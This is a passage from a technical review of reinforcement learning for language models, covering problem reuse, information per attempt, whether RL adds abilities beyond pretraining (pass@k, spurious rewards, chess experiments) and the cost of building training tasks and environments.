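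ScaleRL, the team's final method, combines the best of these choices and mostly uses existing techniques. It reached a higher ceiling than the team's versions of four published methods, including DeepSeek's. The model's AIME scores also rose, so the gains were not limited to problems from the same collection. A run that mixed maths and code followed a similar curve in each subject.

The formula applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so the study is less informative about how many problems a developer needs. Khatri and colleagues did not test whether 500,000 problems would have raised the ceiling, and they left scaling laws for the amount of training data to future work.

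The largest run lasted 7,400 steps. How often the model saw each problem also depends on the batch size, which the paper states ambiguously. One passage gives it as 2,048 prompts, but elsewhere the same number is listed alongside the usual batch size of 768, which counts attempts (16 at each of 48 problems). The 2,048 is therefore probably also a number of attempts, 16 at each of 128 problems. If it were the number of problems, the run would have needed nearly five times as many attempts per GPU-hour as the team's smaller runs.

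At 128 problems per step, the model went through the 52,000 training problems about 18 times and made about 15 million attempts. Each attempt could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. If the average was half that, the model wrote about 100 billion tokens. If the problems were as long as DeepSeek's, they would total only about 6 million tokens.

### How often a problem can be reused

Eighteen passes over the same data would be a lot in pretraining, where Chai and Xiong found that, for a compute-optimal model, repeated text loses half its value after four or five passes. Reinforcement learning seems to allow more repetition, probably because the model writes new attempts each time it returns to a problem.

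*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this directly by varying the number of different problems while keeping the total number of times the model saw a problem the same. With a total of 50,000, for example, the model could see 50,000 problems once, 2,000 problems 25 times or 500 problems 100 times. Each smaller set had the same mix of difficulties as the full one. Performance did not drop significantly with up to 25 passes through the problems, but the model clearly overfit with 100.

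A developer could therefore replace a large set with one about 25 times smaller, as long as it keeps the same range of difficulty. That result covers only maths problems. Training on a single problem has succeeded, so far more repetition can sometimes work, though it may depend on finding an unusually good problem.

Tan and colleagues also measured how the share of unsolved test problems, L, falls as the amount of training data D grows:

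log L = −k·log D + E

The constant E depends on the model. The slope k was larger for larger models, so they learned more from the same problems, but this advantage levelled off above about 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues' formula is a power law, whereas Khatri and colleagues found a ceiling. The two findings are compatible if Tan and colleagues' runs ended before the curve flattened, since their formula describes the phase of rapid improvement.

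### How a problem set wears out

A set of problems also becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt gets the same score.

Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, measured how quickly this happens. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 MATH problems. At the start, there were almost no problems that the model solved on every attempt. Within 50 steps, it solved more than half of the problems on every attempt, and that share later settled at about 75 percent. That left about 3,000 problems, and not all of those were still useful, because the model failed every attempt at another 5 percent or so.

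The simplest remedy is to stop using compute on these problems. Khatri and colleagues permanently removed a problem once the model had solved it in at least 90 percent of its attempts, which raised the ceiling slightly. Other developers draw extra problems at each step and keep only those with mixed results. This saves compute but does not create new problems.

Xu and colleagues make easy problems harder by joining them together. Suppose one problem is to find the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7, and another is to find the area of a rectangle with sides 4 and 9. A language model calls the first answer X, replaces the 4 in the second problem with Y, and adds the condition that Y is 3 less than X. The model in training has to solve the first problem to solve the second. The final answer is still 36, so nobody has to work out a new one.

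In principle, 12,000 problems give about 144 million ordered pairs. Xu and colleagues built a set of 199,000 and compared average scores over six tests of maths and general knowledge:

| Starting model | 12,000 original problems | 12,000 joined problems | 199,000 joined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 30.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 33.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 37.5% | 40.9% | 41.8% |
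| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 29.2% | 40.7% | 39.7% |

Most of the gain came from making the problems harder. Using 17 times as many problems added about one point for three of the models and lowered the fourth's score. The very large gain for the 30B model may partly reflect a poor comparison run, since ordinary training left it barely ahead of the 4B model. Training in stages on single problems, then joined pairs, then groups of three raised the 4B model's average to 36.4 percent.

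At the other extreme, a developer can make a problem easier by adding a hint, or give the model more attempts at it. A higher token limit can also help. Wachi and colleagues compare the limit, H, with the average number of tokens, T, that a model needs to reach its first correct solution:

ξ = H / T

If ξ is far below 1, the model almost always runs out of tokens before it finds the answer. If ξ is very large, it nearly always succeeds, and each round of training adds little. In the experiments, learning was most efficient when ξ was between 1.5 and 2. For a problem that takes 4,000 tokens on average, the best limit would be 6,000 to 8,000. As the model improves, T falls and ξ rises, so a problem that was at the right level becomes too easy.

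Developers can also adjust the difficulty of the problems during training. Wachi and colleagues cite one project that selected problems with a success rate near 50 percent, and another that kept those with a rate between 20 and 80 percent. Zhang and colleagues have the model make one attempt at each problem in a batch and use past results to choose the most informative one. Only that problem gets the full number of attempts. With 32 problems and 16 attempts each, this cuts the attempts per step from 512 to 47.

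### At most one bit per attempt

Information theory helps explain why intermediate success rates work best and why reinforcement learning takes so much computation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Learning that an event with probability p has happened gives −log₂ p bits.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord used this measure to compare the two kinds of training. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A partly trained model can already predict much of the text, so it gets less information from each token. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of one in eight.

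In reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical length for reasoning problems around the time of o1. For long tasks with tools, a rough guess is a million tokens.

| Tokens per attempt | Most information per token | Pretraining's 3 bits per token, compared |
|---|---|---|
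| 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 3,000 times as much |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times as much |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3 million times as much |

Usually the model gets less than 1 bit, because the result is partly predictable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applies the standard formula in the essay *bits per sample*. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result of an attempt contains on average

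H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. For a success rate of 5 percent, this is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.074, or about 0.29 bits.

| Success rate | Information per attempt |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 5% | 0.29 bits |
| 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 95% | 0.29 bits |

Patel compares reinforcement learning with imitation, using a problem whose answer is a single token. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 5 percent, it gets 4.3 bits of information from seeing that answer, but only 0.29 bits on average from being told whether its own guess is right. If the probability is one in 100,000, it gets 16.6 bits from the answer and less than 0.0002 from the verdict on its guess. Patel also assumes that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about as much compute as the last. On that assumption, a model trained only by reinforcement learning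 would spend most of its compute at success rates where it learns almost nothing.

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts at problems during reinforcement learning. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so the model received at most 5.3 million bits from these marks. At 3 bits per token, pretraining would provide that much information in about 1.8 million tokens, and DeepSeek had pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens.

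The experiments by Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, support the idea that reinforcement learning stores little new information. The company used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small addition to each of its matrices, the large tables of numbers that hold most of the parameters. A matrix W becomes

W′ = W + γBA

where B and A are much smaller matrices and γ is a constant. In the smallest version, called rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, this means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

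When the company trained Llama-3.1-8B by reinforcement learning on maths, rank-1 LoRA did as well as training all 8 billion parameters. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA for this model has about 3 million parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token provides information, low-rank LoRA fell behind full training once the dataset was too large for it. The company had predicted this difference from the information argument. The experiment shows that a small change to the model is enough, but it doesn't measure how much information the model learned.

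### What the bit count leaves out

Ord's figures are upper limits. A model may learn only part of the information in its training text, so the true ratio could be smaller than the table suggests. Ord still thinks models learn much of it. By Ord's estimate, GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can hold about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is enough capacity for about 3 bits per token, though the model may not have filled it.

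A more important objection is that some bits are more useful than others. Ord gives the example of a hasty forum comment, whose exact wording hardly matters. But the result of an attempt at a task is always relevant to that task. Patel adds that a web page may contain instructions for a task but not the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) builds on this objection to explain why reinforcement learning works. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every token, including many that don't affect whether it can do a given task, so most of the resulting adjustments are noise for that task. Reinforcement learning provides far less information, but all of it concerns whether the model succeeded. The essay says that clear gains can appear within ten steps. With R1-Zero's 512 attempts per step, ten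 steps would provide at most 5,120 bits.

Such a small amount can be enough if the model already has the necessary skills. Suppose it knows 32 ways to approach a type of problem and uses each equally often. Identifying the best one takes only 5 bits of information, although learning all 32 took far more.

The essay also argues that reinforcement learning works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. Fine-tuning provides a training signal for every token in those attempts, so a simple count of bits would favour it. If reinforcement learning does work better, that would be strong evidence that the goal of training matters more than the number of bits, but the essay gives no measurements for the comparison.

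Developers can also get more information from each attempt. If a programming task has ten tests and the reward is the number passed, the 11 possible scores can provide up to 3.5 bits. For an attempt of 10,000 tokens, that is still about one 9,000th as much information per token as pretraining provides. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but doubts that a model could use more than a few of them.

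Scoring each step of an attempt would provide more feedback, if developers could do it reliably. A teacher model can provide still more by scoring every token the student writes, as in on-policy distillation. Developers can also predict the result partway through an attempt, which saves the compute needed to finish it. All of these methods need another source of judgement, such as more detailed tests, a trained grader or a stronger model.

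The replies do not rebut the claim that scarce information limits what reinforcement learning can teach. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts the bit count and concludes that reinforcement learning can make only small, precise changes to a strong model and could not teach a language from scratch. The essay says this limit is why mid-training on examples similar to the target tasks has become more important. Mid-training raises the success rate before reinforcement learning starts and leaves less for it to teach. Ord expects the shortage of information to make progress narrower, because each task teaches a model little beyond the skills it rewards.

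## 2025 to 2026: whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws out what pretraining left

Reinforcement learning makes a model succeed more often. If that is all it does, the trained model can do only what the pretrained version could already do given enough attempts, and the supply of human text still limits how capable models can become. If it also adds abilities, developers can raise that limit with more tasks and more compute. Researchers have been testing both possibilities since April 2025, mostly on small models, and they disagree even about how to measure the difference.

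### Counting the problems solved in k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k gives a rough idea of which problems a model can solve at all. If a model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test has ten problems, and before reinforcement learning a model solves each one in 5 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them in 90 percent of its attempts but never solves the other four.

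| Attempts (k) | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but the base model solves more of the problems when both get 18 or more attempts.

In practice, researchers make n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

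where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 2 correct attempts out of 128, for example, pass@16 is 23.5 percent.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. For maths, they compared Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B with RL-trained versions that other teams had released, using six tests that ranged from grade-school problems to AIME. They also tested models on programming and on maths problems with images.

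The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two RL-trained models known for strong AIME results began nearly 30 points ahead but fell behind as k grew. In the team's own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

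A base model could reach a right answer by guessing, so the team read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. It had solved 25 GSM8K problems at least once but in fewer than 5 percent of its attempts at each, and for 24 of them at least one attempt had sound reasoning throughout. On AIME, the same was true of five of the six clear cases. Guessing is even less likely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

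Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helped the models find solutions more efficiently but didn't give them new ways to reason. However, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's traces did better than its base model at every k, so imitating a stronger model did expand the range of problems it could solve.

In the main comparison, the maths models' RL training used only GSM8K and MATH, which are fairly easy datasets. The team left open whether RL-trained models would eventually overtake the base model with much longer training. They suggested that training with tools over many steps might provide the new experience that single-answer problems lack.

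### Random rewards and remembered tests

Two months later, an odder result seemed to support the same view. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. The model's score on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly did not improve with random rewards.

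Random rewards contain no information about which attempts are right, so whatever the model gained must already have been in it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping in GRPO, which limits how much a token's probability can rise, for example to 1.2 times its previous value. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, while one at 0.9 never reaches it because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. Clipping therefore restricts increases for rare tokens more than for common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code without running it, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65 to over 90 percent during training.

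In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a simpler explanation, that the model had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60 percent of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
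| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of the truncated MATH problems, often without seeing the actual question. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training corpus. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and rewards for wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

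Some of the reported gains also came from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt uses the company's official chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement from RL comes from learning that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that a model with better reasoning should at least beat its base version prompted with a few worked examples, since adding these requires no training.

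*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation. It notes that the problem collections used for its RL training are not among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math, and attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to changes in how varied the model's attempts are. But a web corpus can contain copies of problems from unlisted collections, and Wu and colleagues' evidence concerns the test problems rather than the training problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. It adds that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which Qwen2.5-Math cannot have seen.

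Contamination is probably not the full explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The strings contained no real problem to remember, so the instruction alone must have triggered existing behaviours that training then strengthened.

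These findings also weaken some of the 2025 evidence on how little data RL needs. Yiping Wang and colleagues succeeded with a single training problem, but they used a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model and the same 500 test problems. Yue and colleagues' comparison is less affected. A base model may do well at large k on MATH partly because it has memorized the answers, but the 9-point gap was on Minerva, where the Qwen models that Wu and colleagues tested had memorized almost nothing.

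### What pass@k rewards

At large k, pass@k gives almost the same credit for a problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts as for one that it always solves. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) makes this criticism precise with a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and the formula above gives the weights:

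pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ from 0 to 1

All values of τ have equal weight when k = 1, but when k = 128, half of the weight is on success rates below 0.54 percent. In the ten-problem example, Cover@0.5 is zero for the base model and 60 percent for the trained model, whereas the base model ranks higher by pass@64.

Another proposed fix for pass@k, CoT-Pass@k, counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judging model accepts its reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this stricter measure adds little for newer models, as its average difference from pass@k fell from 19.7 points in an older generation of models to 4.1 in a newer one. The paper also found that allowing longer attempts changed pass@64 by more than 50 points, so an apparent limit on a model's ability can be a result of the token limit.

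Some RL-trained models stay ahead of their base model as both get more attempts at each problem. Yin and colleagues pooled the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026 and found that three trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Base beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. Reasoning errors on MATH also fell, from 26.6 percent of answers to about 20 percent, so the gains did not come only from better formatting. But 32 attempts are too few to contradict Yue and colleagues, whose base models sometimes needed hundreds to catch up.

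### Longer training and combined skills

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA soon offered one answer to Yue and colleagues' open question about longer training. Using a method called prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), they continued RL for many more steps than usual. NVIDIA reports that this widened the range of problems the model could solve, though progress later reached a plateau. Its next method, BroRL, tried to get past that plateau.

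Much of the other evidence for new abilities concerns combining old ones. A model may be able to compute f(x) and g(x) separately but not f(g(x)). Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that RL on combined problems taught models to do this. The skill also carried over to a second kind of task that the model had never practised combining, as long as it already knew the separate steps. They report that next-token training on the same data had neither effect. They also found that the RL model's pass@k advantage over the base model shrank on easy problems but grew on hard ones, which is difficult to explain if RL only makes existing solutions more frequent.

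Practising separate skills with RL is not enough to teach a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models scored more than 69 percent on individual maths skills after RL, but almost always failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on the separate skills improves performance on combined tasks.

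Xu and colleagues, who joined pairs of maths problems into harder ones, also tested their models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 69 percent of these longer chains after RL on pairs, compared with 40 percent after RL on single problems. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80 and 70 percent. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that models trained with RL on the number puzzle Countdown could handle more numbers than they had practised with and build expressions of unfamiliar shapes. The models first learned expressions that divide the work evenly, and remained weak on some long, lopsided ones.

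Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, examined how much a model must already know before RL. They invented an arithmetic in which arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers 0 to 10 and results wrap around at 11. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Others give the result and ask for the starting number. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on two- to five-step solutions that worked forwards through the operations, backwards from the end, or a mixture of both. They then applied RL and tested the models on problems with six to nine steps.

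| Solutions used for fine-tuning | Before RL | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model quickly learned which method suited each kind of problem when both were available, but it never discovered the second method when it started with only one. The backwards-only model reached 96 percent on problems that suit its method and stayed at about 12 percent on the rest. Harder practice problems were also necessary, because RL on short problems improved neither single-method model. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue had found in 2025 that RL strengthens reasoning when its problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining.

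Krishnamurthy and colleagues then joined problems into chains. If fine-tuning had included two-part chains, RL extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without chains in fine-tuning, RL brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. They acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. A possible reason is that RL can develop the skill of combining problems only if the model already manages it occasionally.

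### Experiments that control pretraining

Nobody can search a commercial model's pretraining corpus for every skill that appears after RL. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, therefore pretrained a model with 107 million parameters entirely on 3.14 billion tokens of generated stories about people, objects and family relations. In the pretraining stories, an object went through at most four events, with few distractions. The tests used longer chains of events and more distractions, and an attempt counted as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were right.

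RL raised pass@128 for following events forwards, inferring a rule from examples, and applying a relationship to a new case, even on kinds of stories that neither pretraining nor RL had covered. These gains were about 50 to 70 percent as large as those on the kinds of stories used in RL. Applying a relationship to a new case improved mainly at pass@1 and much less at pass@128, the pattern Yue and colleagues had described. RL made the model worse at reasoning backwards to a missing event outside the stories used in RL.

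This is good evidence that RL can extend a model's range, because the researchers knew exactly what the model had seen and did not count lucky answers. But 80 percent of the full reward depended on matching the correct reasoning, so the model got more guidance than it would from a check of the final answer alone.

Better preparation also raises what RL can achieve in ordinary language models. Wu and colleagues report that *OctoThinker* (2025) improved Llama models both before and after RL by giving them additional mid-training on high-quality maths text. This result suggests that some of Qwen's advantage in RL comes from its training text and that other models can acquire it.

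### Chess as a model of the whole process

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how pretraining and RL interact by training language models to play chess. They collected 54 billion tokens of human games from the website Lichess, writing each move as four tokens from a vocabulary of 81. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters.

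Post-training used 156,000 chess puzzles, each with a single correct sequence of moves. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to write out several possible continuations and then choose one. The training traces contained only chess moves, and another pretrained chess model had proposed the continuations. In RL, a model received a reward of 1 if all its moves were correct and 0 otherwise. The team applied RL to 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

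The results followed a simple law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the success rate on puzzles of medium difficulty with one attempt each, L the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, and C the compute used for RL. C_ref is a reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOP. The first term is the success rate at that amount, and it depends only on the pretraining loss:

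f(L) = 0.031 + 130 · e^(−12.85L)

Lowering the loss from 0.50 to 0.45, for example, raises the predicted success rate from 24 to 43 percent. The second term, g, is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grew with model size and more strongly with pretraining data, with ten times as many tokens adding 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. Better pretraining therefore gave a model a higher success rate and faster improvement with RL compute.

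When the team predicted each run from the others, the typical error was about 2 percentage points. It rose to nearly 5 points when they left out every run of the largest model, so predictions for larger models are less reliable. The law also applies only before improvement slows down. The 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough to approach a ceiling like the one found in ScaleRL. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss.

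### Dividing compute between the two stages

Shen and colleagues combined their law with a Chinchilla-style formula for pretraining loss to calculate how best to divide compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP between pretraining and RL. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20 percent where the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28 percent where it was 680 million. Switching to RL early isn't worthwhile on a small budget, because a poorly pretrained model gains too little from it. As the budget grows, more pretraining brings diminishing returns and RL becomes the better use of additional compute.

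This split maximises success on the first attempt. At pass@16, the larger models hardly improved during RL and sometimes became slightly worse, so extra pretraining was often more useful than extra RL. A developer who can check many attempts and keep the best would therefore choose a different split from one who needs a single reliable answer.

The trend matters more than the exact percentages, because the predicted success rate changes little near the best split and even the largest budget is only about 1/2,000 of the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model.

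### Easy and hard puzzles

Because chess has a limited number of legal moves, the team could see how RL changed the probability of each one. If RL only sharpened the model's existing preferences, it would raise every probability to the same power α and rescale the results to add up to 1:

p_RL(move) ∝ p_SFT(move)^α

Raising probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent to the power α = 2 and rescaling them to total 100 percent gives about 78, 20 and 2 percent. The most likely move becomes more likely, and the order of the moves stays the same. In a 50-million-parameter model, the best single value of α after 750 steps was 1.35, but this sharpening accounted for only 17 percent of the change.

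On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely under the fine-tuned model. On hard puzzles, it more often moved a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the top three. It also more often raised the probability of a wrong top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three, which helps explain why pass@16 barely improved.

Shen and colleagues describe the rare correct moves as "nearly absent" before RL, but their 5 percent threshold includes moves that repeated sampling would often find. A model that plays a move 4 percent of the time has a 48 percent chance of playing it at least once in 16 attempts, and will almost certainly play it in 128. For a single move, the result is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' claim. The result matters more for longer solutions. If a puzzle requires three such moves, the model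 solves it about once in 16,000 attempts, so RL that makes each move likely would make solvable a puzzle that was out of reach in practice.

RL also led the models to consider better moves, but it made their search wider rather than deeper. They still struggled with long continuations.

### From chess to maths

To see whether the pattern holds for text, the team pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly maths from the web, and saved 14 versions during pretraining. It fine-tuned each version on worked solutions, then applied RL with 24,900 problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and the versions with more pretraining improved faster. These results support the link between pretraining and RL, but the team used only one model size, so the experiment does not test how to divide compute between them.

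Chess lacks much of what makes human text valuable. The models need no facts about the world and no command of language, and every puzzle has one correct solution that a program can check perfectly. The pretraining games were also examples of the same activity the models later practised, whereas most web text has little to do with any particular task. The experiment therefore cannot show how much general text a language model needs. It also cannot show what to do when text runs out, because every model trained on its games only once.

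### The positions that survive

The claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base version is no longer tenable. Zhu and colleagues' small model is the clearest counterexample, because its pretraining data was fully known and its reasoning had to be correct. One can still defend the weaker claim that many RL runs on familiar kinds of problems mainly make existing solutions more reliable. Greater reliability can be a large practical gain, because few users can make 128 attempts and recognise the right one. An agent that needs 50 correct actions in a row finishes 61 percent of its tasks if each action succeeds 99 percent of the time, but only 8 percent if each succeeds 95 percent of the time.

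The pretrained model still mattered in these experiments. The forwards-only and backwards-only models never found the missing method, and in chess the better-pretrained models kept their advantage after RL. Human text therefore remains a source of the methods and basic skills that RL selects and combines, but it does not set a fixed limit, since harder tasks can extend what a model does with them. How far they can extend it is still uncertain, because the largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion parameters and most of the evidence for new abilities comes from much smaller models and artificial tasks.

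## 2025 to 2026: tasks and environments become the scarce input

Training on harder tasks can extend what a model can do, but someone has to make those tasks. Existing collections of maths and programming problems become less useful for training as models improve. They also give little practice in the work that developers want agents to do, such as repairing software, filling in spreadsheets and using websites. In 2025, a market developed for tasks of this kind, and researchers began to use language models to build them automatically.

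### What a task has to preserve

Suppose an office worker files a colleague's travel expenses. The work starts from a particular state of the accounts, depends on receipts and company rules, and follows a request that the colleague may have made partly in conversation. When the worker finishes, the accounts have changed, so nobody can repeat the task. To turn it into training data, a developer needs a copy of everything the task depended on as it was before the work began, a statement of what the colleague wanted, the tools to do the work, and a way to grade the result.

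The developer must also be able to reset the environment so that every attempt at the task starts from the same state. If the first attempt deleted a receipt, the second might fail only because the receipt was missing.

Programmers already preserve most of this for their own purposes. Version control keeps earlier states of a program, and containers package the program with the other software it needs. Bug reports describe what somebody wanted, and automated tests can serve as graders. Hall argues that this is why agents came to software first.

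Other professions have left no comparable public record, which is why Hall says post-training data has no commons, or shared public stock. Web text needs cleaning but already exists, whereas nobody may ever have recorded the missing parts of a task. Hall therefore thinks that building tasks "looks less like curation and more like manufacturing".

### From 90,000 pull requests to 500 tasks

Even in software, much of the raw material for tasks is unusable. SWE-bench, a 2023 test of software repair, draws on pull requests (proposed changes to a program) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. A pull request was usable only if it addressed a problem that somebody had described and came with a test of whether the change worked.

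| Stage | Number left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests collected | about 90,000 | 100% |
| Merged, linked to a described problem and with changed tests | 11,407 | 13% |
| Working tasks | 2,294 | 2.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified, after human review | 500 | 0.6% |

Most of the 11,407 candidates failed because the team could not rebuild the old version of the program or got errors when running it. OpenAI later hired 93 experienced Python developers to review 1,699 of the 2,294 working tasks. They flagged more than two-thirds, often because the description was too vague or the tests were unfair. A later audit found about a sixth of the 500 remaining tasks were faulty.

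Developers can make training tasks in the same way that SWE-bench's test tasks were made. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated version of this method called SWE-rebench, which turned 450,000 pull requests into 21,336 tasks. They also describe SWE-smith, which adds bugs to working programs, for example by having a language model introduce subtle errors, and keeps only the bugs that make at least one existing test fail.

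### What developers pay

Barber and Denain's interviews from early 2026 are the best public source on prices. Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis supplied the figure for simple websites.

| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A replica of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful replica of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
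| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

A replica can support hundreds of tasks. If each replica is used for 200 tasks, the simple website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack replica adds $1,500. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, which it can reuse for later models.

Buyers also want tasks that a model solves occasionally, and several people told Barber and Denain that a success rate of 2 or 3 percent is enough. A task that the model never solves may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested including some tasks that the model can't solve yet, because they become useful later in training.

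In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $200 to $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if it all went to tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. But $1 billion is small next to spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026.

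Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write tasks and grade models' answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. About 91 percent came from companies that develop foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $400 million in those six months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) gives an idea of the top rates. Even if every contractor earned $400 an hour, the money would pay for about a million hours of work. Some of this work isn't for reinforcement learning tasks, since Mercor also sells evaluations and other data.

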